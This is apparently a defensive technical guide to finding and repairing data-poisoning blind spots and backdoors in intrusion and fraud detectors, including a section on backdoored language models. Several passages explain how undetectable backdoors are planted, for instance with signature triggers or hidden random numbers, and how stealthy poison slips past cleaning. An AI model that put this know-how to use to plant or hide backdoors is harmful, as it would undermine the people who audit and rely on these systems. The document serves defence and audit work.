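| When did the gap appear? | Right after one batch of data entered training | It was always there, or it grew as traffic changed | Tests of earlier versions can date it but can't explain it |
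| Does removing certain records close it? | Yes, and removing random records doesn't | No, but adding varied examples does | Retraining can show that the records caused the gap, but not intent |
| Which labels are wrong? | Mainly those on records with the marker | Those on similar records with and without it | Relabelling shows the pattern; only provenance shows who set the labels |
| Who supplied the records? | One sender, account or supplier, within a short time | Many unrelated sources over a long period | Provenance only |
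| Did anyone change records or labels later? | An account made edits that nobody can explain | The edits match documented corrections | Provenance only |
| Has anyone used the gap? | Attacks with the marker began soon after the model update | Attacks never carry the marker, or always did | Incident records, though a backdoor may still be unused |

No single sign is enough to tell poisoning from ordinary error. An infected machine can supply many similar records without any poisoning because its user does the same thing every day, and an adversary with many accounts can make poisoned records look unrelated.

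A provenance log can show that an account relabelled 40 records on a Tuesday night, but not whether the account's owner was careless, dishonest or the victim of a stolen password. To find out, investigators need evidence from outside the model, such as login records, messages or other activity by the same attacker.

How common each cause is also matters. Suppose poisoning causes one in 100 of the gaps a team finds, and a certain sign is 20 times as likely to appear when poisoning is the cause. Seeing the sign raises the odds of poisoning from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. That justifies a closer look at the records but not an accusation. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 80%. But signs are often related. A burst of records from one sender and a gap that appeared just after it may reflect the same event, so they shouldn't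 count as independent signs.

If the records needed to tell poisoning from ordinary error no longer exist, the team should report the cause as unknown. It can still repair the blind spot, but should first save a copy of the old model and its training data.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Even an auditor with full access to the model can miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

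One version uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether certain small details of an application form a valid signature for the rest of it and, if they do, overrides the model's verdict. An auditor who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to set it off. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. An auditor who reads the model's weights might notice the signature checker but still couldn't produce a working trigger.

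Another version stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler model, which computes many random combinations of its inputs and learns only how much weight to give each one. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. An auditor would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to tell these numbers from ordinary random ones. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

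Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption. They haven't shown that these hidden patterns would survive further training by the usual method for deep networks. The signature version can survive such training because its designer can build the network so that the training doesn't change it.

Both versions require control over the model or the random numbers used in training it, which outsiders who only send traffic or make payments don't have. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoned data would probably fail to meet their strictest standard, since existing defences can detect its traces in a model's internal signals. They have not proved this, and the checks that failed in the network experiments show that an auditor can't rely on any one defence.

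*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a proof about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned records. To plant such a backdoor, the adversary needs a training procedure that can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. An auditor with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and obtain a model that recognises the triggers about as well. The adversary therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complex for the auditor to learn this way.

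Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models partly memorised their training examples, but on new examples both they and the auditor's models did no better than guessing.

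The proof doesn't include a method for getting those examples, which is usually the hard part. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that searches a suspect model for likely triggers without prior knowledge of them. When a trigger consisted of one or two pieces of text, the auditor needed no more examples than with perfect information. With three to eight pieces, the auditor typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. As in the search through flow features, each additional piece multiplies the number of combinations.

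The proof doesn't cover clean-label poisoning, because that attack doesn't change the labels. It also doesn't cover models from outside suppliers who controlled the weights or the random numbers. No inspection of such a model, however thorough, can rule out a backdoor. A bank that wanted more assurance would have to check the training and supply the random numbers itself, or obtain proof that the supplier generated them honestly.

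## Cleaning the data, repairing the model and rechecking past events

Once a team confirms or strongly suspects a blind spot, it first stops further losses and saves the evidence. It then finds the records that caused the blind spot, repairs the model, retests it and rescores past events.

### Containing the gap and saving the evidence

A temporary rule can cover the gap within hours. If a fraud detector misses refund fraud at one merchant, for example, the rule can send every large refund there to an analyst. The rule should catch more than the exact pattern the team found. Kaneko points out that some backdoors respond to any input that meets a general condition, not just to one fixed pattern, so an adversary who knows the condition can create a new trigger whenever the defender blocks one.

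The team can also bring back a model from before the blind spot appeared. That model wasn't trained on newer attacks, so it is safer to run it alongside the current model and raise an alert if either flags an event. This can double the number of false alarms if the two models rarely raise the same ones.

The team should stop automatic retraining, because the next version of the model could learn from the same suspect records. Before changing anything else, it should save read-only copies of the model, its exact training data, the history of the labels, the code that computes the features and the inputs the model misjudged. It should copy customer histories and anomaly baselines first, because they may change within minutes.

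### Tracing a miss back to training records

The team can use a missed attack to find the training records that caused the miss. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for doing this in neural networks by elimination. It requires the exact input that the model misclassified, the model and all its training data.

1. For each training record, estimate how the model's final layer would change if the model forgot that record.
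2. Split the records into two groups with similar effects.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one group, by training it to give every answer equal probability on those records while keeping its answers on all the others.
4. Run the missed attack through the copy. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, clear that group.
5. Split the remaining records again, and repeat until no more groups can be cleared.

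In one image experiment, the original model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%, as calculated from average losses. Unlearning a clean group of data raised this to 98%, while unlearning the poisoned group lowered it to 0.1%.

Shan and colleagues also tested the method on a malware detector trained on 600,000 files. The method found 98.2% of the poisoned files, and 99.2% of the files it named were poisoned, compared with 2.1% and 0% for two older backdoor defences adapted for the same job. Each trace took about 58 minutes. Adversaries who tried to confuse the tracing lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the researchers didn't test those tactics with the malware backdoor.

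The first round of elimination can also show that poisoning wasn't the cause. After an evasion attack or an ordinary error, forgetting either group should change the verdict, so the method rules out neither group and stops. In tests on five datasets, it never attributed such a miss to poisoning. However, the method would probably mistake a batch of missed frauds for poison if they had been labelled legitimate in good faith, because those records also cause later misses.

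Shan and colleagues warn that an adversary might deliberately cause a missed detection that implicates an innocent data supplier. They recommend that a person check the result against reliable provenance records before anyone takes lasting action.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) later reported that the method also does less well when the training data is unbalanced. Half the files in the malware dataset were malicious, but attacks and frauds are usually a tiny share of a detector's data, so the 99.2% may not hold for intrusion and fraud detectors.

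The other problem is duplicate poisoned records. If two contributors supply the same ones, making the model forget one contributor's data leaves the other copy in place, so the wrong verdict doesn't change and the method may clear both contributors. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring whether each training record pushes the model in the same direction as the missed attack does. A record's score doesn't depend on how many copies exist. UTrace then averages each contributor's highest scores, so a few poisoned records aren't masked by thousands of clean ones. It identifies contributors, not individual records.

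For jointly trained models, Jia and colleagues had the coordinator save participants' updates every ten rounds and later measure how much each participant contributed to the miss. An honest participant with many benign records can also make a model more likely to answer "benign", so the method compares each participant's effect on the missed input with its effect on an unrelated input given the same label. In simulations, most with 100 participants, a fifth of them malicious, the method correctly classified 95% to 100% of participants as honest or malicious. The tests used images and short texts, not network traffic or payments.

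Such methods work only if someone saved the right data during training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of backdoored code suggestions, notes that developers of code-completion models don't keep the gradients that some tracing methods need. Detectors built from decision trees have no such gradients. For those detectors, the team can collect the training records most similar to the missed attack and run the retraining comparison described earlier, with and without those records.

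### Correcting or removing the records

If a record's label is wrong, as with missed frauds and mislabelled attacks, the team should correct it and keep the record in the training data, because these are the examples the model lacked. Clean-label poison already has the right label, and relabelling it as malicious would teach the model another false rule, so the team should remove it.

Spelter and colleagues suggest that a team that knows which features form the trigger, but not which records are poisoned, either remove every record that matches the trigger and retrain, or prune the network as they did in their experiments. Removal may also delete some clean records, so the team should check how many records it loses from each machine or customer group.

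### Cleaning data when the trigger is unknown

Some of the researchers who poisoned the CTU-13 botnet detector later developed a defence against that attack. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the adversary can't change labels, so all the poison is among the records labelled benign. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have any data known to be clean.

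1. *Choose a few features.* A decision tree ranks the features by how well they separate benign from malicious records. The defence keeps the top 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic, and the top 16 of about 2,300 for malware.
2. *Cluster the benign records.* An algorithm called OPTICS looks for dense groups of similar records and decides for itself how many there are. It sometimes found more than 1,000.
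3. *Start from the largest cluster.* The defence treats this cluster as clean and trains a first model on it and all the malicious records.
4. *Add clusters in rounds.* It measures the model's average loss, or error, on each remaining cluster, adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss, and retrains. It repeats this until it has added 80% of the clusters.
5. *Discard or patch the rest.* Discarding removes the remaining clusters. Patching keeps their records but replaces the most important features with values drawn at random from the clusters already accepted.
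6. *Train the final model* on the result.

Clean-label poison has to look suspicious to the model despite its benign label. This mismatch gives the poisoned records a high loss, so the defence tends to add their clusters among the last.

The table shows average results for gradient-boosted trees on the botnet data.

| Training data poisoned | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, discarding | F1, discarding | Attack success, patching | F1, patching |
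|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0.86 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.45% | 0.95 | 10.95% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.15% | 0.95 | 9.75% | 0.93 |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 0.87 | 9.3% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 0.97 | 10.95% | 0.95 |

Discarding stopped the attack almost completely, but F1 varied from 0.86 to 0.97 and the false positive rate from 0.02% to 0.21%, or 200 to 2,100 false alarms per million harmless rows. Patching let through more attacks and gave a higher F1 at only two of the five poisoning levels, though it avoided the worst drops. A team would have to compare the two on its own data before choosing.

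With the same procedure, the neural network's F1 after discarding was only 0.46 to 0.65, compared with 0.93 for the clean network in the earlier study, and 11% to 32% of the poisoned records still got into the training data. The cleaning method can be applied to any type of model, but the cleaned data isn't always good enough to train one.

On malware data, discarding suspect data cut the attack's success rate from 25–99% to 6–21%. Patching failed, since with 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 68% of the time after patching, compared with 59% with no defence.

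Severi and colleagues also tried to keep more clean data by removing only clusters whose loss fell unusually far when added to the training set. With the trees, this kept F1 at about 0.97, but the attack still succeeded up to 53% of the time.

### Why stealthier poison gets through

The earlier study also included a trigger generated to resemble normal traffic. With this trigger, between 31% and 65% of the poisoned records remained in the trees' training data when the defence stopped adding clusters. These records had values closer to those of normal traffic, so the model's loss on them was lower and the defence added their clusters sooner.

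That trigger was also weaker, succeeding 30% to 62% of the time without any defence. Severi and colleagues add that an adversary could mix important and unimportant features to keep poisoned records from clustering, though the attack would probably work less often.

Missed frauds are probably an even harder case, because thefts like those that got past the filters in Paladini and colleagues' study might also have a low loss. Severi and colleagues didn't test the clustering defence on payments.

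### Checking the largest cluster

The procedure depends on the first cluster being clean. This was a reasonable assumption in the botnet and malware experiments, because the largest cluster usually held at least half the training set and the adversary supplied at most 5% of the training data. That amount of poison can't form the largest cluster, but some of it can still end up in that cluster.

Suppose the largest cluster holds five million of the ten million training records, and 500 records in that cluster are poisoned. The cluster is 99.99% clean, but the poisoned records make up 50 per million of the whole training set, the rate at which Spelter and colleagues' brute-force backdoor worked every time.

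The assumption is weakest for a detector with a separate model for each machine, because an intruder may have produced most of a machine's data. The largest cluster could then be the intruder's traffic.

A team can check the cluster in several ways before relying on it:

- Look up who supplied its records. A cluster that came mostly from one machine, account or contractor is a poor starting point.
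- Review a random sample. By the earlier formula, 2,995 reviews that find no poison put its share below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but 0.1% of five million records is still 5,000. Reviewing can therefore rule out heavy poisoning but not light poisoning.
- Start again from a different set, such as traffic from recently rebuilt machines. Clusters that are accepted from one starting point and rejected from the other need a closer look.
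- Add harmless records with a known test marker to an isolated copy of the data and count how many the defence discards. If most of them get through, similar poison probably would too.

### Other ways to repair the model

If tests of earlier model versions show that the blind spot appeared in June, the team can retrain on data from before the suspect records arrived and add later records only from sources the audit has cleared. A team that fine-tunes its detector must also go back to weights saved before those records arrived. The team doesn't need to know the trigger, but the model loses recent examples, including new kinds of attack. Gradual poisoning, such as the Boiling Frog attack, may have no clear starting date.

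Severi and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia, an existing fine-tuning method, on the botnet neural network. It trains the model on random labels until the model forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with clean data. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data didn't stop the attack. With 5%, attack success fell from about 65% to 30%, and with 10% it fell further but not to zero.

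Producing clean data on that scale takes a lot of work. For a detector trained on ten million rows, 5% is 500,000 rows, which would take over 8,000 hours to verify at a minute each. The method also doesn't suit tree-based detectors, which have no standard fine-tuning procedure.

Deep Partition Aggregation is an ensemble method with a proven guarantee against poisoning. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 160 of 250 models vote "malicious" and 90 vote "benign", an adversary must change 35 votes to force a tie, so 34 poisoned records can't change the verdict, whatever they contain.

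The guarantee means that poison can't change the verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. Guarding against even a little poison also takes many parts. Severi and colleagues cite a result on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where 250 parts guaranteed half the verdicts against just nine added or deleted records. Splitting the data that many ways would leave each part with only two examples of an attack that appears 500 times in the full data, so the models might hardly learn it. Severi and colleagues think such defences hurt performance too much for security products, which can tolerate very few false alarms.

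Goldwasser's earlier work proved that some backdoors are undetectable, but *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers that wrap around at a fixed value, like hours on a clock, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum.

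The same trick can work on a model. If the true answers nearly follow a linear function, the defender can calculate the answer for one input from the model's answers on several random inputs. The adversary's trigger is in the original input, which the defender never submits. The random inputs look like ordinary cases, where the model is mostly accurate. The defender only needs to be able to query the model, so in principle the method could be used on a detector from an outside supplier.

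The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues cover cases where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. Their opening example is screening tax returns for fraud, but they don't show that real fraud follows any of these functions. They call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in practice. A team can't yet use these techniques to repair a working fraud detector.

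### Retesting the repaired model

The repaired model has to catch the attacks that exposed the gap, including some that the team did not use in the repair. If it catches only the ones used in the repair, it may just have memorised them. The team should also stage new attacks with the suspected trigger, as many and as varied as in the earlier seeded tests.

Comparing the old and repaired models event by event, on both ordinary traffic and attacks, can reveal side effects of the repair. Discarding data can remove the only examples of an unusual but legitimate activity, or make the model miss something it used to catch. Anomaly baselines and customer histories that contain the bad records also need rebuilding, even if the main model passes every test.

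### Rescoring past events

The team can use the repaired model to search past events for attacks or frauds that the old one let through. But most of those events may be in the repaired model's training data, labelled harmless by default. A model tends to reproduce the labels it trained on, so it could miss the attacks or frauds the team is looking for when it rescores those records.

To recheck six months of payments, the team can train six versions of the repaired model, each leaving out a different month, and score each month with the version that didn't train on it. The team should compute each payment's features from what the bank knew at the time, but leave confirmed frauds out of the customer's history, because an early theft may otherwise make later ones look normal.

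In this invented example, a bank rescores 60 million payments that its old detector passed. The repaired model flags 30,000 of them, or 0.05%. Five analysts can each review 30 payments a day for 20 working days, a total of 3,000. They begin with random samples from three groups:

| Newly flagged payments | Number | Frauds in the sample | Estimated frauds in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the confirmed pattern | 1,200 | 30 of 100 | 360 |
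| Share a card, device or account with a known missed fraud | 4,800 | 5 of 100 | 240 |
| Neither | 24,000 | 1 of 200 | 120 |

The analysts find 36 frauds in the 400 sampled payments. They then review the other 1,100 payments in the first group, 1,300 more from the second and 200 more from the third. They can expect to find another 396 frauds there, for a total of about 432 out of an estimated 720. If they reviewed the same number of flagged payments, 3,000, at random, they would find about 72 frauds.

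The extra reviews in the third group will probably find only one fraud, but they could reveal a second pattern. The estimate for that group is also very uncertain, because one fraud in 200 reviews is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.35%, which would mean about 560 frauds instead of 120.

If the main aim is to recover money, the bank can rank payments by the chance of fraud multiplied by the amount it could still get back. A payment with a 5% chance of fraud and €2,000 recoverable scores €100, so it ranks above one with a 30% chance and €50 recoverable, which scores €15. Some payments may need to move up the list because the deadline for reversing them is close.

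A security team would rank machines instead of individual flows, because one intrusion can produce thousands of flows. It would start with machines that hold sensitive data or whose other logs are about to expire.

### Why a clean result doesn't clear the past

Even if the bank reviewed all 30,000 flagged payments, it wouldn't find every missed fraud. If one passed payment in 20,000 was fraudulent, as in the earlier example, the six months would contain about 3,000 missed frauds, and the flagged payments would include an estimated 720 of them, less than a quarter.

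A rescore that flags nothing also doesn't rule out past attacks. Suppose staged tests show that the repaired model catches 90% of attacks with the trigger. If one such attack did occur, there is still a 10% chance that the model missed it again. The repair may also have removed only the backdoor the team knew about and left another in place.

The stored data may also be incomplete, because a sensor dropped packets during the attack or an intruder deleted logs. If a poisoned model ran for six months but the company keeps flows for only 90 days, the team can't rescore roughly the first three months. It would need other evidence for that period, such as records from the affected machines, customer disputes or reports from outside the company.

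## Controls on retraining and the rules that require them

A repaired detector soon retrains on new data, often from the same sources as before, so its owners need to repeat the audit's main checks at every release. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cyber agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends validating a model each time new data or user feedback enters it. If a detector retrains weekly, most of these checks have to be automatic.

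### A release gate

A release gate is a set of checks that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the live one. It needs a protected test set, a fixed collection of labelled events that never enters training. Nobody who trains the model or labels its data should be able to change this set.

The old and new models score the same events, so the team can list every verdict that changed. In the invented example from the first section, poisoning reduced the attacks caught from 9,500 to 9,481 out of 10,000. Retraining usually changes other verdicts too, so suppose the full list looked like this:

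| Attacks in the test set | Old model caught | New model newly misses | New model newly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the poisoned pattern | 19 of 20 | 19 | 0 |
| All others | 9,481 of 9,980 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 9,500 of 10,000 | 79 | 60 |

McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two models on the same cases, uses only the changed verdicts:

(79 − 60)² ÷ (79 + 60) = 2.6

The result is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the overall comparison raises no concern. But of the attacks the old model had caught, the new model missed all those with the pattern and only 0.6% of the rest. Grouping the 79 newly missed attacks by technique, machine and source would reveal this gap.

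The team should also run both models on recent live events, although most of these have no reliable labels. If the old model raises 10,095 alerts on a day's traffic and the new one raises 9,600, the 5% drop could consist of 800 alerts that disappeared and 305 new ones. Someone should explain each large group among the 800 before release. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet, because it won't change any of these verdicts.

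Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss slow poisoning. If the gate allows detection on any network route to fall by one percentage point, and each monthly version loses 0.9 points on the same route, every version passes, but detection there falls by almost 11 points in a year. Each new version therefore also needs a comparison with a much older one, preferably one that predates any data the team doubts.

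The new model then runs beside the live one, but its verdicts trigger no action. An attack that occurs about once a month has only a 39% chance of appearing in a two-week trial, so the team should run seeded tests during the trial. Unlike a stored test set, these tests also check the live data feeds.

The team also needs a tested way to restore an earlier version of the model. It should save each version with its feature code and customer histories, practise switching back, and keep several versions, because the most recent saved version may contain the same poison.

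The main drawback of a gate is slower adaptation. A two-week trial leaves a new kind of attack without coverage for two more weeks unless someone writes a temporary rule. Some releases can't wait. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. A model released this way should still go through the full gate afterwards, because otherwise the emergency route becomes the easiest way for poisoned data to get in.

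### Rejecting batches that make the model worse

A team can also test each batch of new data before accepting it, a method researchers call "reject on negative impact". The team trains one model with the batch and one without, and rejects the batch if the model trained with it does worse on the protected test set by more than a preset tolerance. This can stop crude poisoning, such as flipping a large share of the labels.

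Checking whether a new batch lowers the detector's test score is much weaker against a narrow blind spot. The poison in the example lowers the score by only 0.19 percentage points. Two training runs on identical data can differ by that much if training involves random choices, so a tolerance tight enough to catch the poison would also reject many harmless batches. If the test set doesn't contain the pattern, the poison won't lower the score at all.

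The rule can also reject data the detector needs, because the first examples of a new attack may increase false alarms until the model has seen more of them.

Setting a separate tolerance for each attack pattern makes the rule more useful, but it still covers only known patterns and takes more computation. Judging ten sources separately requires at least eleven training runs, one with all the data and one without each source.

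### Control of labels

A second reviewer should check a random sample of benign verdicts without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Suppose someone wrongly closes 40 alerts as benign, and the second reviewer recognises every wrong verdict they see. The company in the earlier inventory rechecks one closed alert in 20, which gives an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 40. If it rechecked one in 50, the chance would be 55%. With ten wrong verdicts instead of 40, the chances fall to 40% and 18%.

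That company's analysts closed about 40,000 alerts as benign, so rechecking one in 20 takes 2,000 reviews, or 333 hours at ten minutes each. Rules that close alerts automatically need their own samples.

Capping any one party's share of the data works best for anomaly detectors such as Kloft and Laskov's, where an adversary's share of the traffic limits how far the baseline can move. A cap is impossible if each machine has its own baseline, but the team can pool data from similar machines. In a pool of 50 machines with equal traffic, one infected machine supplies 2% of the data. But the pooled baseline will be less sensitive to behaviour that is odd for one machine and normal for the group.

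Such caps do little against backdoors. In a training set of ten million rows, a 5% cap allows 500,000 rows from one source, a thousand times what Spelter and colleagues' brute-force backdoor would need. Caps also discard useful data from busy legitimate machines, and an adversary with many accounts can keep each one under the cap.

The limit on any one source's share of labels should apply to each type of case, because a source that supplies few labels overall can still supply most of the labels for one type. Randomly assigning each type's cases to several people prevents any one of them from deciding how the model treats that type, though training more people to judge specialist cases takes time.

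Separation of duties means no one person can both create a blind spot and approve it. The people who label training data shouldn't control the protected test set, and the people who train a model shouldn't approve its release. The Federal Reserve describes "effective challenge" in its guidance as review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A team of three may have to borrow a reviewer from another department, which slows releases. Separation also won't stop two people who collude.

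### Traceable data versions

The team should be able to reconstruct the exact data used to train each model it has released. The NSA and its partners recommend a cryptographically signed ledger where people can add entries but can't change existing ones undetected. Whoever revises a record signs the new version. Before each training run, the system checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team stops training and audits the database.

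This makes it hard to change old records or labels secretly. It doesn't help if the record was poisoned when it arrived.

These controls require storage and key management, and they slow down corrections. A permanent ledger can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data, and the agencies acknowledge that teams may need to remove old material. A team that does so can keep a signed note of what it deleted and when, but it can no longer retrain the old model exactly.

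### Detectors that don't share the training data

The agencies also recommend combining several distinct models, because poison may affect only some of them. But Chathoth and Lee's backdoor worked in several types of neural network trained on the same data, so an independent detector needs different data and labels as well as a different design. The Federal Reserve similarly notes that, for banks' models in general, relying on the same data can make several fail at once.

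Fixed rules are independent in this sense because they don't learn. A bank that delays every large first transfer to a new account limits its losses whatever its model has learned. But the rule also delays honest customers, and fraudsters can learn to keep their transfers small enough to avoid it.

A second learned detector can nearly double the number of false alarms. Reviewing only a daily sample of the events it alone flags takes less work, but won't stop attacks as they happen.

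### Official advice in the US

The NSA guidance is advisory. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) only encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The agencies' advice on provenance and signatures suits detectors well, but some of their advice on poisoning doesn't. They suggest that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. A team that followed this rule would probably mistake a Boiling Frog attack, which poisons the training data gradually, for drift.

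The agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned records. In the logistic regression example, this works only if the added data includes correctly labelled attacks with the marker, which a team can't produce without knowing the marker. They also suggest filtering out unusual records before every training run. This is still worthwhile against crude poisoning, but such filters did poorly in the experiments on network flows and bank transfers.

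NIST's taxonomy defines terms for these attacks but imposes no requirements. For broader controls, the NSA guidance refers to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance for banks in use since 2011. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), lists the other documents they withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. A bank whose audit policy still cites SR 11-7 needs to update that policy.

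The replacement, SR 26-2, sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents, so a bank has to set its own controls for a language-model assistant that triages alerts.

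Much of SR 26-2 is useful for an audit for blind spots, including validation before first use, continued monitoring and checks on vendors' models. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. For fraud, that comparison requires random reviews of payments the model passed, because the recorded outcomes are incomplete.

### Binding duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate protection against attacks that include data poisoning. Most intrusion and fraud detectors probably fall outside the high-risk category, although the official interpretation is still a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, cover several relevant cases:

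| System | Position under the Act and draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Tool that detects financial fraud in credit applications | Not high-risk if fraud detection is its main purpose, even if its output feeds into a credit assessment |
| Tool that assesses a person's creditworthiness and also flags fraud | High-risk if fraud detection is secondary |
| Anti-money-laundering system | Outside the credit category unless it is linked to a credit assessment and also intended for one |
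| Intrusion detector used solely for cybersecurity | Outside the critical infrastructure category |
| System that stops a plant's equipment when it behaves abnormally | Can be high-risk if it directly protects people or property and a designated critical operator uses it |

Insurance is less clear. The law firm William Fry notes that the category for pricing and assessing risk in life and health insurance has no exception for fraud detection. A tool that does this work and also detects fraud would be high-risk, while a separate fraud detector with its own purpose might not be.

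Even for high-risk systems, these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended article doesn't define a significant change, so it is unclear whether routine retraining would count.

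Technical standards are late as well. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared. Other laws on payments, data protection or network security may already bind a detector's owner, whatever the detector's status under the AI Act.

### The audit record

A one-page record lets the person approving a release see the evidence and its limitations together. This invented example is for a bank's card-fraud detector. The interval for the protected test set is two-sided, and the other confidence limits are one-sided. Each has 95% confidence on its own, so the confidence that all of them hold is lower.

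| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 14, compared with versions 13 and 8; checksums for the model, feature code and thresholds |
| Data | Training snapshot and label history of 1 November 2026; protected test set 3 |
| Protected test set | Caught 9,512 of 10,000 frauds: 95.1% (94.7% to 95.5%) |
| Changed verdicts from version 13 | 64 frauds newly missed and 67 newly caught; no pattern lost more than three |
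| Staged refund frauds | Flagged 59 of 59; miss rate below 5% |
| Staged account takeovers | Flagged 58 of 59; miss rate below 7.8%, so the test did not establish the required 5% |
| Random review of passed refunds | No fraud in 598; fraud rate below 0.5% |
| Way back | Staff restored version 13 and its customer histories in 12 minutes |
| Not tested | Unknown triggers; business accounts; the other banks' data behind the shared model |
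| Decision | The head of fraud risk, who doesn't manage the model team, approved release. Analysts will review all suspected takeovers until the model passes a new set of 93 tests with no more than one miss |
| Next audit | At the next model version, or by 1 March 2027 if there is none |
| Reasons to repeat it early | A new data source or labelling rule; a change to the shared model, features or thresholds; an unexplained fall in alerts; a missed fraud that matches a tested pattern; misuse of an account that can edit labels |
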